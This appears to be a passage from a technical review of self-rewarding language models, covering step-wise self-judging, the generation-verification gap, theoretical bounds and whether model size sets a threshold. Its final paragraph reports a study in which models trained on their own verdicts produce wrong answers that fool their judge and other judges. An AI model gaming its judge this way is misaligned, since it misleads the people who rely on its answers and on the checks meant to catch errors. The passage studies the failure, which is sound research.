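*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the smaller model did at least as well. Its plain baseline scores whole solutions with Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt. In the process-based loop, the model builds a solution one step at a time, writing six candidates for each step and comparing them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution continues from the chosen step, and DPO trains the model on the pairs of chosen and rejected steps. If all the candidates tie, the model discards the previous step and tries again. The three passes used 400, 800 and 1,200 questions.

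The table gives mean accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | What the model judges | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | whole solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B | whole solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 7B | single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B | single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

In the plain loop, the 7B model gained 1.2 points on average and the 72B model lost 1.3. These averages are noisy because they give full weight to two small competition sets, AIME2024 and AMC2023, on which one question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Without those two sets, the plain loop added 0.9 points at 7B and 0.2 at 72B, and the process-based loop added 2.6 and 1.3. The plain loop therefore did very little at either size, and having ten times as many parameters didn't help.

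The scoring method is a more likely cause. When GPT-4o scored whole solutions to hard mathematics problems, its agreement with human evaluators was 0.32, but 0.88 when it compared single steps. If GPT-4o can't score such solutions reliably, a 72B model probably can't either.

The same study tested both models' judging on the same 500 pairs of steps. With three examples in the prompt, the untrained 7B model picked the better step 57.2% of the time and the untrained 72B model 73.4%. After supervised training that included about 4,200 judging examples, their accuracy rose to 92.8% and 95.6%, and it stayed within about a point of those levels in later rounds. This training narrowed the gap between the models from 16 points to 3, so training a small model on judging examples may improve its grading more than increasing its size would.

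However, those examples relied heavily on outside help. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B selected the pairs, OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the two agreed. The test pairs went through the same filter, so they are probably easier than many of the comparisons a model makes when choosing among six of its own steps.

### Measuring the lead of judging over answering

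Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the lead directly. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and grade each answer once, then compared the answers that the model rated well with all of its answers:

gap = J(answers kept after self-grading) − J(all answers)

The generation-verification gap is the gain in average quality, J, from filtering a model's answers. On a mathematics test, J is the share of correct answers. A model that is already 99% correct can gain at most one point, so a second measure, the relative gap, divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%.

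On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute for at least some grading methods, including the one closest to the original self-rewarding judge, in which the model writes a justification and then a score. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with a different slope for each model family. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, which graded by giving a probability that the answer was correct, the absolute gap was 3.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 1.5 billion, 4.7 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 72 billion. The 72-billion model judged well but had fewer mistakes left to remove.

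Song and colleagues also conclude that small models can't improve themselves. For Llama-2-7B and two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative with nearly all grading methods. This fits Llama-2-7B's decline in *CREAM*, although *CREAM* ranked answers by implicit reward rather than by the model's written verdicts. But one of those Qwen models had the 3.4-point gap above, so even at that size the result depends on how the model is asked to grade.

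The task mattered as much as the model. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters had a gap of even one point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, had a substantial gap. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, while the 7B version gained nothing. This is the clearest size threshold in any of these studies, but it doesn't apply to arithmetic word problems, where much smaller models had a gap.

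When Song and colleagues repeated the process on Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. They trained mainly on answers that passed the filter, so a DPO loop, which also trains on rejected answers, might keep improving for longer, as the Llama-3.1-70B run did. They also found that, for a fixed judge, the gap shrinks as the answering model becomes stronger, so even a judge that training hasn't damaged may be too weak by M4.

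The models in *Mind the Gap* are now old, and newer small models do better. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) tests a related method, in which a model builds training data by writing eight candidate answers and checking them itself. Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.2 points in mathematics, 4.4 in science and 2.1 in coding, while Qwen3-8B gained 4.6, 2.7 and 5.0. The smallest model's gains were less consistent, and it lost 0.9 points on one hard benchmark. Still, it improved in all three areas after training on data it had checked itself, which is evidence against a minimum size of several billion parameters.

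In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models are better at recognizing facts than stating them only at some stages of training. They taught invented facts to eight models, one smaller and one larger from each of four families. All eight could recognize a fact before they could state it, but this lead usually closed as training continued. A model can therefore lack the lead because it knows a fact thoroughly or because it doesn't know it at all, which may explain the trivia result. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the old ones, while recognition declined more slowly and held up better in larger models. The false answers used to test recognition came from outside the model, whereas in self-rewarding training a model has to reject its own mistakes, which it already finds plausible.

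### What the theory proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* treats the quality of the starting model mathematically. Because its reward is the log-probability of the model's own answer, training makes likely answers even likelier. The paper describes the starting model, π_0, by a "policy condition number":

κ_0 = E[1/π_0(y*(x)|x)]

where y*(x) is the model's most likely answer to prompt x and E is the average over prompts. If the most likely answer always has probability 0.5, κ_0 is 2. If it always has probability 0.01, κ_0 is 100. A high value means an unsure model.

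The first theorem concerns one round of training on n examples. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1/2 or less. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, there are hard cases in which the share of failures is at least

√(κ_0 · log|Π| / n)

whatever algorithm one uses, where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. An unsure model therefore needs more data. The theorem describes a worst case, however, and doesn't show that a typical unsure model fails.

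The second theorem covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is, again up to such factors, at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that both are above zero, that the model class contains the best model for the training objective, and that the penalty for moving away from the previous model is small. κ_0 appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n at 10,000 and c at 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding overcomes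 a poor start.

This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The definition of c includes the starting model, so 1/π_0(y*(x)|x) cannot exceed 1/c, and √κ_0 cannot exceed 1/√c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the one that stays, and extra rounds can at best halve the bound. A starting model with low confidence also makes c small, which keeps the remaining term large however many rounds follow. Defining c over only the later rounds might avoid this problem, but the theorem would then assume that the later models are confident, which is much of what it is meant to prove.

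The theorems also concern confidence, not correctness. In the paper's idealized update, the new probabilities are proportional to π_0(y|x)^(1+1/β), so with β at 1 the model squares its probabilities and rescales them. If it gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the update moves these to 69% and 31%. If the right answer starts at 40% instead, it falls to 31%, which also counts as progress under the theorem. With this reward, a model improves only on prompts where its most probable answer is already good, so starting quality in the everyday sense still matters.

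Differences between the original method and the theory limit how much the theory can explain. A prompted judge can prefer an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, which the theory's reward can never do. The paper's training loss also fits the size of each reward difference, while ordinary DPO uses only the order of the two answers.

The theorem is also less useful for long answers. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. If c is that probability and n is the 3,964 pairs from the first pass of the 70B run, 1/√(nc) is about 600 before dividing by δ and γ. The bound applies to a share of prompts, which can't exceed 1, so a value in the hundreds is uninformative. The theorem is more useful for answers of a few tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

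The theory doesn't imply a minimum number of parameters either. Model size affects the bounds through the range of models that training can choose from, and a larger range makes the bounds worse. A large model could still benefit from being more confident at the start, but the paper contains no measurements of κ_0 at different sizes.

### Size and what varies with it

The main evidence for a size threshold comes from Llama-2-7B, which lost accuracy from the first pass, and Llama-3.2-3B, which collapsed on the safety task and stayed flat on AlpacaEval. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both tasks. The results of two separate studies are therefore consistent with a minimum somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters for the Llama 3 family.

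No single size cutoff fits all the models, though. It would have to be above 7 billion parameters to exclude Llama-2-7B and below 4 billion to include Qwen3-4B, which gained seven points on MMLU-Pro. Those two models had different tasks and rewards, but Zhu and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro with the recipe they used for Qwen3-4B, and the larger model's judgments of its own answers increasingly diverged from GPT-5's.

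Parameter count is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By their developers' accounts, Llama-2-7B trained on 2 trillion tokens, Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion and the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Llama-3-8B therefore had more than eight times the compute of Llama-2-7B at nearly the same size, and even Qwen3-0.6B had about one and a half times as much. If a model's lead in judging comes from compute, as *Mind the Gap* suggests, that would help explain why Llama-2-7B did worse than some smaller, newer models.

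The models also differ in instruction tuning. In *CREAM*, the chat version of Llama-3-8B started 46 points above the base version of the same size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models of different sizes with the same pretraining data and tuning. The three Llama models in the temporal study nearly meet this requirement, but the 3B model belongs to a later release than the other two.

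Judge accuracy would be a better variable than model size if the published figures were comparable, but they come from different tests. The 70B model ranked 78.7% of its test pairs correctly, measured against volunteers' rankings of whole answers. The 7B mathematics model got 92.8%, but it had to pick the better of two steps that stronger models had already found easy to tell apart, so its higher score doesn't show that it was the better judge. The lower figures for other small models come from other tests. Finding out whether the 70B judge was more accurate than the small ones, and by how much, would require testing them all on the same pairs.

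A bigger judge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about arithmetic word problems while suppressing their written reasoning. The judge accepted 72% of answers at the start and 94% at the end, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. It was therefore wrong about at least 52% of answers at the start and 74% at the end, so its fidelity was far too low from the beginning. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families and judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Even when judges from three families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of these errors.
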